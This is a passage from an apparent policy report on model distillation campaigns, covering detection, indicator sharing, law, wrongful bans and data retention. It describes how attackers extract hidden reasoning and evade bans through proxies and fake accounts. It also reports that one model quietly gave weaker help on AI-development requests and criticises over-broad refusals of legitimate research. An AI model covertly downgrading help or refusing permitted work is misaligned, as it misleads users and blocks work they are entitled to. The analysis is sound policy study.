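After a ban, traffic from the banned accounts falls to zero whether or not the campaign has stopped. A better measure is how much similar traffic appears elsewhere:

share displaced = rise in matching traffic on other accounts ÷ traffic lost from the banned accounts.

If the banned accounts sent 1 million exchanges a day and matching traffic on other accounts then rises from 50,000 to 750,000 a day, about 70 per cent of the campaign has moved to those accounts. This figure is a minimum, because traffic will no longer match if the operator also rewrites the prompts.

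Several other signs suggest displacement:

- A burst of sign-ups, or of activity on dormant accounts, follows within hours of the ban.
- New accounts take up a job where the old ones left off, for example at problem 40,001 of a numbered set.
- Traffic grows on an older model, through a cloud company or through a routing service.
- Another provider sees the same prompts for the first time. When Fable's safeguards frustrated Zhipu, its employees took their hacking exercises to a competitor's model.
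- Resellers keep selling at the same price. If bans were making accounts scarce, prices should rise, although growing demand would raise them too.

A laboratory that can no longer keep accounts open may buy other people's conversations, as SenseTime did, which leaves no trace in the provider's own traffic. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, thinks direct attacks may be simple enough to stop, but that buying conversations is much harder to prevent.

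One piece of outside evidence suggests that the defences have slowed a developer down. Zhipu planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November but missed the date, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). An unnamed person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Zhipu instead released GLM-5.4, built on an existing, smaller model. One anonymous source is weak evidence, and a model with about 3 trillion parameters can be late for many reasons. But if the source is right, Zhipu could not move all its copying elsewhere.

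### What companies can tell each other

A campaign may move from one provider to another, so each sees only part of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, already exchange information about distillation. Anthropic also sends technical indicators to cloud companies and the authorities.

An indicator is a detail that lets someone else recognise the same operator.

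| Indicator | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed instruction found in many requests | The same campaign at several companies | The operator can rewrite it in minutes |
| A network address | A proxy server or a shared base | Someone else may be using it next week |
| A payment card or device, in coded form | Accounts with the same owner | Families and colleagues share them |
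| A name for the suspected organisation | Which subsidiaries and resellers to check | Other companies may repeat a wrong accusation |

Companies can compare payment cards without sending each other the numbers. Each runs its card numbers through the same hash function, which turns a number into a fixed string of characters, and they look for matching strings. An ordinary hash is poor protection because someone who knows a card's first six digits has only about a billion possibilities left, and a computer can try them all quickly. The companies therefore need to mix a secret key into the hash and guard it.

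Anthropic's handling of the dating-app studio is a good model for deciding who gets which indicators. Anthropic published the domains and network address that it believed the studio controlled. It gave Apple and Google details of how the apps evaded store review, and told other AI companies how the studio was using their models.

Cloud companies and routing services need to act on the warnings they receive. Anthropic can't search Amazon Bedrock's traffic for a suspicious prompt, because it doesn't receive that traffic. It can send Amazon the prompt's pattern, and Amazon can search whatever traffic it has kept. A routing service can identify which of its customers sent a request and cut off only that customer.

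The advisory from the NSA, CISA and the FBI asks model providers, cloud providers and aggregators to cooperate in this way by comparing activity to reveal campaigns spread across all of them. The White House had already promised in its April memo to tell AI companies about foreign campaigns, help them coordinate and work with them on best practices, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. Axios reports that the government also planned to share the tactics used in the campaigns.

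Government help could matter most for the resale market, which no single provider controls. ASIS International describes a House committee's investigation of two public collections of relay software. Other people had copied and modified them about 11,000 times, so removing the originals would achieve little. The committee also found accounts openly advertised on the shopping site Taobao, where top listings showed 50,000 transactions. A provider or investigator could buy one of these accounts and trace it, though the seller would have others.

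In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) favours sharing threat intelligence because it also helps against other kinds of misuse. She warns that some measures against distillation could backfire by making American companies less competitive or diverting resources from other important threats.

### Privacy and competition law

Network addresses and payment details can be personal data, so a provider needs a lawful reason to share them and should send no more than the recipient needs. Prompts are even riskier to share. Moonshot's relayed requests contained its customers' surveillance footage and working passwords, and sending them to Google as evidence would expose the same people again. A provider can usually share the instruction the operator inserted and leave out the customer's question.

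Sharing indicators also spreads mistakes from one company to another. If OpenAI and Google automatically banned everyone on Anthropic's list, a student whom Anthropic had wrongly flagged would lose access to all three companies' services. Each company should treat another's indicator as a reason to investigate, because according to the earlier table, investigating an account requires much less confidence than banning it.

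Competition law also poses a problem because these companies are rivals. If they agree on which customers to refuse, the agreement could look like a boycott, and conversations about accounts can easily drift into prices and sales. Exchanging technical facts and letting each company decide for itself is safer, but it makes it harder to coordinate bans on the same day.

American law has an antitrust exemption for sharing cybersecurity information. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) noted in July that Congress had extended the exemption only until 30 September 2026 while it considered a longer renewal. He suggests official guidance or a new law to clarify that companies may cooperate against distillation. Such clarification seems well worth having, since uncertainty about the exemption discourages careful companies most.

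### Contract and computer-misuse law

A provider's contract lets it close an account that breaks the terms, without going to court. Suing for damages is much harder because the name on the contract may be false, the company behind it may be in China, and the provider would have to put a value on its losses from the copying.

Copyright offers little help, according to Sokhansanj. Distillation doesn't copy the model's code, and the provider usually has no copyright in the model's answers because an AI system can't be their author.

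Computer-misuse law is more promising. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes unauthorised access to computers. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people don't violate the Act merely by using their legitimate access for a forbidden purpose. Breaking a ban on distillation in the terms of service is therefore probably not enough to violate the Act.

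In *United States v. Cuomo*, an appeals court upheld convictions of people who got around a barrier by entering others' credentials on a state website to reach protected records. A distiller using a stolen API key is in a similar position. Sokhansanj thinks the law could also cover someone who returns through false accounts or proxies after a provider has cut them off.

If so, a ban can be useful even when the traffic comes back. The operator might have argued before the ban that it had only broken a contract, but now it knows that it is not welcome, and opening a new account under another false name is evidence that it chose to evade the ban. The provider should therefore record when it closed each account, what notice it gave and how it linked the replacement. Attributing the accounts to a company matters here too, because a court can convict only a person or an organization.

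A penalty would be difficult to enforce even after a win in court. Just Security considers unauthorised access a more direct legal fit than trade-secret theft, but points out that prosecutors can rarely enforce an indictment against someone in China. Microsoft's legal action against Storm-2139 got further, partly because the court could let Microsoft seize a website.

### Are reasoning traces trade secrets?

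A trade secret is valuable information that its owner has made reasonable efforts to keep secret. An answer that anyone with an account can obtain is unlikely to qualify, and collecting 151 million answers does not obviously change that. However, in *Compulife Software v. Newman*, an appeals court let a claim over mass copying of online insurance quotes proceed. Sokhansanj argues that the case differs from distillation because it involved a private database and allegations of copied code.

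He also wrote that the case would be different if distillers could get full, non-public reasoning chains, but that there was no evidence of this. In February, Anthropic had already accused Moonshot of trying to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. In September, it reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek had succeeded, and OpenAI described a similar campaign against its own models.

Given these reports, much of Sokhansanj's objection no longer holds. The companies encrypt the traces and keep them from ordinary customers, and OpenAI's tests on student models showed that the traces are valuable. American trade-secret law treats misrepresentation as an improper way to get a secret, and these operators used false accounts.

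The defence would also have good arguments. The model returned the text in reply to a request, and no one broke the encryption. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract earlier reasoning from GPT-6 Astra worked 54 per cent of the time, and a defendant would ask whether a company that left such a gap had made reasonable efforts to protect that reasoning. Reverse engineering is also lawful. A model asked to restate its reasoning may produce text that differs from the original trace, so the provider would have to compare the two.

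The argument also covers less than the companies might want. Getting Claude to write out its reasoning in the visible answer, as Alibaba did, is a weaker basis for a claim than restoring an encrypted trace, because an ordinary customer could ask for the same thing. The visible answers that Moonshot passed to its users remain ordinary outputs. Courts have offered little guidance so far, and one recent suit that based a trade-secret claim on jailbreaking settled before a judge ruled on the merits.

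### Sanctions and pending bills

Just Security's article argues that technical defences cannot deter laboratories that face no penalty, and proposes penalties that increase in stages. The government would first put the laboratories on the Entity List, so exporters would need a licence to send them American technology. To list a laboratory, the government needs only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that it acts against American security or foreign policy interests. A new sanctions order would then bar American cloud companies from supplying the laboratories with computing power for training, and could penalise individual engineers and proxy operators. If the copying continued, the government would freeze the laboratories' assets and cut them off from American business.

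The first stage has a discouraging record. The United States put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, yet Anthropic attributes more than 3.4 million exchanges in the summer of 2026 to it. Listed companies have also set up new subsidiaries within weeks of being listed. Harsher sanctions might work better, but the article acknowledges that China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals.

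In November 2026 the US government restricted exports to seven companies, including the Alibaba subsidiary Apex, but for a different reason. IANS's *US curbs exports to Megaspeed, Alibaba unit* (2026) reports that officials cited a risk that advanced computing equipment would reach unauthorised users. Alibaba denies that Apex diverted restricted chips and says it will contest the listing, according to Stanciuc's *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (2026).

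Two bills in Congress deal directly with distillation. One, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would have the government identify and punish foreign companies that extract American models' capabilities. It passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously on 22 April, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging the government in mid-November to pass it.

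Critics object that the bill relies too heavily on breaches of companies' terms of service, which are private contracts that can change at any time. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何映辰, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a proposal to cover only deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. The bill would also create a public list of attackers, and critics want a published summary of the evidence for each name. Both changes would improve the bill. The public evidence for several of the 2026 attributions is thin, and the accusers are often competitors of the accused. The Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, warns that a badly drafted law could make ordinary academic benchmarking a crime.

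The milder AI Cyber Defense Act would direct NIST, the American standards agency, to write voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, October 2026). NIST would first have to define these attacks and distinguish them from the ordinary sharing of open models.

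That definition also matters to American companies because, as Johnson notes, they face lawsuits from writers, artists and news organisations whose work they allegedly used for training without permission. If the companies persuade Congress that learning from someone else's text is itself theft, the plaintiffs will quote that argument against them. A law aimed at false identities, stolen keys and evaded bans would give the plaintiffs less support.

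## Keeping the service usable for legitimate customers

Even under a law aimed only at false identities and stolen keys, providers would still have to decide which accounts are false, and they will sometimes get it wrong. When they do, an honest customer can lose an account, a day's work or a product launch. Outsiders know little about how often this happens, because Anthropic publishes only a few totals and OpenAI publishes fewer.

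### Bans, appeals and reversals

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2026), up from 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). For the second half of 2025, Anthropic reports the appeals and reversals in the table below, and No AI Lockout, a campaign about users who lose their accounts, quotes the company's figure for bans.

| | July to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
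|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans reversed on appeal | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals as a share of bans | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Reversals as a share of bans | 0.12% | 0.37% |

These totals cover every kind of violation, so they don't show how many bans were for distillation. The share of appeals that succeeded tripled between the two periods. Anthropic doesn't explain why, but it may have made more mistakes, judged appeals more generously, or reversed one large batch of errors.

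OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page counts government requests for data and reports of child abuse material, but gives no totals for bans, appeals or reversals. OpenAI publishes data on complaints in the European Union in separate spreadsheets. However, OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company counts warnings as suspensions and may record several actions against one piece of content. The number of suspensions therefore doesn't show how many people lost access.

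The number of reversed bans understates the number of mistaken ones, because a ban is reversed only if the customer appeals and a reviewer agrees. More than 96 per cent of the bans in the first half of 2026 led to no appeal. Most of those accounts were probably fakes, opened in bulk by people who had no reason to defend them. But honest customers also give up, especially if they only had a free account or can't understand the English appeal form.

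Reviewers can also reject a valid appeal. In the OpenAI forum thread *Account Deactivated*, rvarella complained that the company was denying appeals without explanation after a bug had closed accounts. A reply, apparently from OpenAI's staff, confirmed that a known issue had wrongly deactivated some accounts and told anyone still locked out to open a support ticket. A few reversals will also be mistakes, since a persuasive fraudster can win an appeal, but they are unlikely to offset the number of honest customers who never appealed.

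### Measuring the harm

A provider could estimate how many of its bans were wrongful by having a second reviewer examine a random sample of the bans nobody appealed. Suppose Anthropic sampled 1,000 of its 11 million bans this way and found 20 mistakes. That would suggest about 220,000 wrongful bans in six months, more than five times the number it reversed. With a sample that size, the true figure could plausibly be between 120,000 and 320,000, but even that range is far more informative than a count of appeals.

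The same method works for blocked requests. The provider also needs to know how many customers the blocks affected, because a thousand wrong blocks are a nuisance when spread over a thousand people but may take a company's product offline when they all affect that product.

Testing a detector on old traffic can make it look much safer than it is. Khilar ran one version of the content monitor on 960 groups of accounts without a campaign and got no false alarms. If those groups were independent, the true false-alarm rate would almost certainly be below about 0.3 per cent. But they came from only 24 weeks, and groups from the same week share the same homework deadlines and news. A monitor that raised a false alarm in 12 per cent of weeks would still have about a 5 per cent chance of getting through all 24 without one:

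0.88²⁴ ≈ 0.05

So the test rules out only rates above about 12 per cent. Error rates also drift, so a provider has to keep measuring them after it launches a detector. When Khilar set thresholds once, using data from early weeks, they produced alarms in 12 per cent of later weeks that had no campaign, against a target of 1 per cent.

Delay is easy to measure, but an average can hide long waits. An appeal counts as successful even if a student gets the account back three weeks later, after exams are over. Providers could publish the median time from a restriction to its removal, along with the wait for the slowest tenth of cases.

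Abandoned sign-ups are harder to interpret, because people who leave don't explain why, and some of them are fraudsters. An experiment can estimate how many honest customers leave because of an identity check. The provider asks a random half of new users for an identity document immediately and the other half only after a month. If 9,100 honest accounts remain in the first group at the end of the month and 9,500 in the second, the early check has driven away about 400 honest customers.

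### Choosing a threshold

Consider again the provider with 10 million accounts, 20,000 of them abusive. Suppose it can run its detector at a cautious setting, which catches 60 per cent of the abusive accounts and wrongly flags one honest account in 20,000, or at a sensitive setting, which catches 90 per cent and wrongly flags one in 1,000. Each abusive account that stays open does $100 of harm, and each wrongful ban costs a customer $400. If the provider bans everyone it flags, the total cost is

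cautious: 8,000 × $100 + 499 × $400 ≈ $1.0 million

sensitive: 2,000 × $100 + 9,980 × $400 ≈ $4.2 million

An identity check harms honest customers less than a ban does. Suppose it takes $2 worth of each customer's time, and 2 per cent of them fail and lose $400 each. The average cost is then $10 per honest customer. The check also stops fewer attackers than a ban, because 30 per cent of them pass.

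| Policy | Cost of missed abuse | Cost to honest customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban at the cautious setting | $800,000 | $200,000 | $1.00 million |
| Ban at the sensitive setting | $200,000 | $3,992,000 | $4.19 million |
| Check identity at the cautious setting | $1,160,000 | $5,000 | $1.17 million |
| Check identity at the sensitive setting | $740,000 | $100,000 | $0.84 million |
| Ban at the cautious setting, check the rest at the sensitive one | $380,000 | $294,000 | $0.67 million |

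Bans work better at the cautious setting. Moving to the sensitive setting catches another 6,000 abusive accounts but wrongly flags another 9,481 honest ones, which is worthwhile for bans only if each wrongful ban costs less than about $63. Identity checks work better at the sensitive setting because most honest customers pass them and keep using the service.

A quick, reliable appeal has a similar effect because it lowers the cost of a wrongful ban. If the provider could restore accounts within an hour, that cost might fall below $63, and earlier bans would make sense.

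The example assumes that the provider cares about its customers' losses as much as its own. If it counts only the $20 subscription it loses with each wrongful ban, banning at the sensitive setting appears to cost $400,000, compared with $810,000 at the cautious setting. The provider will then choose the policy that harms its customers most. This is a good reason to let outsiders see the error rates.

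The averages also don't show which customers are harmed. In the last row of the table, about 190 honest people lose their accounts because they fail the identity check, and anyone without an acceptable document has no way to pass it.

### Charging for blocked requests

Anthropic may charge customers for requests it wrongly blocks. Under the rules in Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, if a classifier declines a request before Claude has written anything, Anthropic charges when the stated reason is biology, the development of competing AI models or an attempt to extract reasoning. It doesn't charge when the reason is cyber harm or a more general kind of harm. If Claude has already begun to answer, the customer pays for the input and any text received. All these requests count towards the customer's rate limits.

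Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* list Fable 5.1 at $10 per million input tokens. A customer whose coding agent resends a 100,000-token conversation and gets a billed refusal therefore pays up to $1 for an empty answer. Twenty automatic retries cost up to $20.

Anthropic says it charges for blocked requests to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and only where it has measured few false positives. The charges are trivial for most honest customers. For example, a customer who sends a million requests a month to Opus 5.5, with 5,000 input tokens each, pays $20,000 for input. If Anthropic wrongly blocks and bills one request in a thousand, $20 of that is for wrongly blocked requests.

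However, errors are unlikely to be spread so evenly. Anthropic warns that ordinary life sciences and machine-learning work can trigger the biology and competing-model categories. The reasoning category catches prompts that tell Claude to fill in a scratchpad before it answers, or to include a "reasoning" field in structured output. Many developers started writing prompts this way when models needed it to perform well. The wording may be in a tool's description, where it is easy to miss, and a product that includes it in every request could fail completely until someone finds it.

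Customers can get around some refusals by asking Claude for a short explanation or a summary of its reasoning. They can also have the API send many blocked requests to another model, but if the refusal is in a billed category, they pay for both attempts. Anthropic doesn't recommend another model for requests blocked as reasoning extraction. Customers who have reworded such a prompt and still can't get an answer can contact support.

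Charging for refused requests discourages an attacker who needs many attempts, provided the attacker is paying. If the attacker uses a stolen key, the victim pays for the refusals too. Anthropic could refund the charge when a reviewer finds that Anthropic blocked a request by mistake, which would cost it little and leave the deterrent in place.

### Who bears the burden

Companies that spread their work over several keys or accounts are among the most likely to be mistaken for an extraction campaign. A mistake also does them more damage, because one decision can stop a whole team's work. The blog post *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately* cites reports of companies losing access to Claude across the organisation, and questions whether administration, appeals and billing remain coordinated afterwards. A company that can't log in may also be unable to download its records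 or cancel its subscription.

Benchmark builders have a similar problem, since Khilar's content monitor flags honest benchmark runs about as often as real campaigns. Using human-written questions did not prevent this in the development tests, where coordinated accounts triggered the monitor 94 per cent of the time with human-written GSM8K questions and 79 per cent of the time with machine-generated ones.

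Safety researchers need to do many of the things that providers now block. They ask models to write out their reasoning to see whether it matches the answer, try to get past safeguards to report weaknesses, and train small models to study how bad behaviour arises. A classifier that sees only the request can't distinguish this research from extraction.

Checks also tend to be strictest where legitimate customers have the least evidence to offer. SecurityBrief UK reports that Anthropic has strengthened verification for the student, security-research and start-up schemes that fraudsters had exploited. Students and new companies have short payment histories, and some have no document that Anthropic accepts.

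People in excluded countries cannot qualify, whatever their work. In mid-June 2026 the US government also barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they lived. Anthropic restored global access to Fable about two weeks later, according to Fortune (2026). A company in Paris that had built a product on Fable could have followed every rule and still lost about two weeks of service.

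### Notice and appeals

Customers react badly to hidden restrictions, as Anthropic learned in June. Fable 5's 319-page safety document disclosed that the model would quietly give less effective help with some requests related to advanced AI development. Researchers objected, and within days Anthropic apologised and promised to make every such case visible, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users...* Anthropic said it would openly send flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and give API customers a reason for each refusal.

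Hidden downgrading can lead a scientist to publish a wrong conclusion. This could happen if the scientist compares two training methods with Fable's help and unknowingly gets weaker help with one of them. A visible refusal would only delay the work by an afternoon.

A provider can give customers useful notice without revealing how its detector works. Anthropic's API returns the policy area behind a refusal, such as biology, without listing the words that triggered it. A ban notice could similarly state the rule, the date and the accounts affected, and explain how to appeal, recover data and stop further charges. Attackers would learn a little from this, but they already know which rules they are breaking.

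An appeal is useful only if someone other than the original reviewer looks at the evidence and can overturn the decision. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in six months. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about 66,000 hours, or full-time work for 64 people over the same period, though complicated cases would take longer. A large provider can afford that staff, even though many appeals will come from fraudsters. Software can sort the queue so that a company with 200 locked-out employees doesn't wait behind a thousand disposable accounts.

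Outside review is also possible, but it depends on the provider handing over the evidence. The Appeals Centre, a European body that settles disputes between users and online platforms, said in its *Transparency Report* (2026) that platforms were unable or unwilling to supply the content it needed in the vast majority of suspension cases. An outside reviewer of AI accounts would face the same difficulty, and prompts that contain other people's secrets would make it worse.

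### Registering researchers and evaluators

Providers could register researchers much as they vet security testers. An applicant would describe the project, the accounts and the kinds of request, and the provider would lift specific blocks for a fixed period. For example, a researcher studying reasoning might get full traces for 5,000 problems but no help with viruses. In return, the applicant would agree to be monitored more closely and to keep the traces out of any commercial model.

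A university email address shouldn't be enough to qualify for researcher access, because fraudsters would apply too. A published record, a named supervisor or a reference from another laboratory would be harder to fake. Researchers without an institution need a separate route, since some of them find serious flaws. A panel that includes outsiders should handle refusals, because a provider may be tempted to turn away its critics.

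For benchmarks, a simpler declaration might be enough, in which the evaluator tells the provider in advance which test they plan to run, from which accounts, when and how many times. Five runs of GSM8K come to about 6,600 requests. If the accounts send roughly that many and then stop, reviewers can ignore the alarm. If they send 60,000 questions that appear in no known test, the declared test doesn't account for the traffic.

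If evaluators declare their accounts to a provider, the provider could give those accounts better service. Some evaluators also keep their questions secret so that nobody can train on them. An independent body could hold the declarations instead, and confirm that an account belongs to an evaluator only after the provider has flagged it. Until then, the provider would treat the evaluator like any other customer, and it would never need the questions in advance.

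### Stored traffic and zero data retention

Detectors that compare requests over time need stored traffic. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one gets past the safeguards, and a provider that deletes each request after answering it will never see the series. But customers such as banks and hospitals often buy zero data retention.

For its strongest models, Anthropic has mostly put detection first. Its *Covered Models* page requires at least 30 days' data retention by default for Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 and the earlier models in both series, including when customers buy them through a cloud company. Anthropic then deletes the data automatically, unless it is part of a safety investigation or must be kept by law. Customers with zero data retention contracts can keep using the other Claude models as before.

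By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the stored conversations, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. When an automated system flags a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a log they can't alter records each access.

Anthropic expected customers to dislike its data-logging requirement and called the decision a real risk to its business, "especially if competitors do not follow", in a statement quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI did not follow. It keeps API traffic for up to 30 days by default, but approved customers can still have zero data retention, and OpenAI promised in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) to keep offering it.

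OpenAI addresses the detection problem with Private Safety Processing. Automated systems look for patterns across a customer's related requests, while the content stays on the customer's servers or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys only the customer holds. OpenAI's staff learn the type and severity of the activity but can't read the text. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that the scheme excludes consumer ChatGPT plans, which never had zero data retention.

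In its developer documentation, OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention for particular models from particular customers, with advance written notice. Under one of these arrangements, its staff may read flagged content if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent a severe risk.

Anthropic has since moved closer to OpenAI's position. According to its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the company worked on the safeguards described earlier with more than 100 customers, including every American bank that regulators class as globally important. The system checks a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse and signs of stolen credentials. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention for their internal business applications. Anthropic's real-time classifiers still check these requests, and the company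 can withdraw the exception.

These arrangements seem sensible for a bank, which wants to know if someone has stolen its keys and has trained staff to investigate. They are less useful against distillation, because copiers spread their work over accounts that look unrelated, and a provider can't easily compare traffic stored separately by hundreds of customers. The risk is tolerable as long as the provider knows these customers well.

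A thirty-day retention period is also short for catching slow campaigns, since an account in Moonshot's relay would need months to send enough queries for Liu and colleagues' test. The provider could delete the text and keep numerical summaries for longer. But a summary that can identify a campaign's subject can probably also reveal that a law firm is working on a merger.

Stored traffic can also help a wrongly flagged customer show that it did nothing wrong. If the provider has kept none, the customer has to supply the evidence. OpenAI lets customers with zero data retention share their own records when they appeal, but this is little help to a company that doesn't keep full logs.

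### The competition objection

Anthropic's commercial terms restrict the use of Claude to develop competing AI models, and the company told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such restrictions are standard in the industry. Critics object to such restrictions from companies that trained their own models on other people's books, articles and code, often without asking. The restriction also applies to honest customers, such as a start-up that pays full price under its own name and wants to train a competing model on Claude's answers.

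Some researchers object to the refusals that enforce the restriction. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the end of hidden downgrading but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argues for the reverse rule, under which the laboratory with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else may. Howard says that the frontier then can't advance, by definition, but a rival could use the best model to build a better one. His proposal would at least stop the leader from using its own model to extend its lead.

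Providers reply that the restrictions protect more than their sales. Anthropic says that copied models lack safeguards and that the large campaigns used thousands of fake accounts. It also wants to keep foreign adversaries from using Claude to catch up with American chips and software. It says the restrictions don't affect the vast majority of coding and machine-learning work.

The fraud argument is convincing against Alibaba or MiniMax, but it doesn't apply to the start-up that used its real name. The safeguards argument does apply to the start-up, but only until it adds safeguards and lets someone test them. After that, the ban mainly protects the provider from competition. The charge of hypocrisy is convincing too, but it doesn't excuse the fake accounts, because writers whose books were used to train Claude gain nothing when Moonshot copies it.

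A narrower rule would forbid using false identities, evading bans, extracting hidden reasoning and copying restricted capabilities. Companies that identified themselves and submitted their models for safety testing could buy a licence to train on ordinary answers. This rule would give Anthropic and OpenAI more competitors, which is probably the main reason they haven't proposed it.
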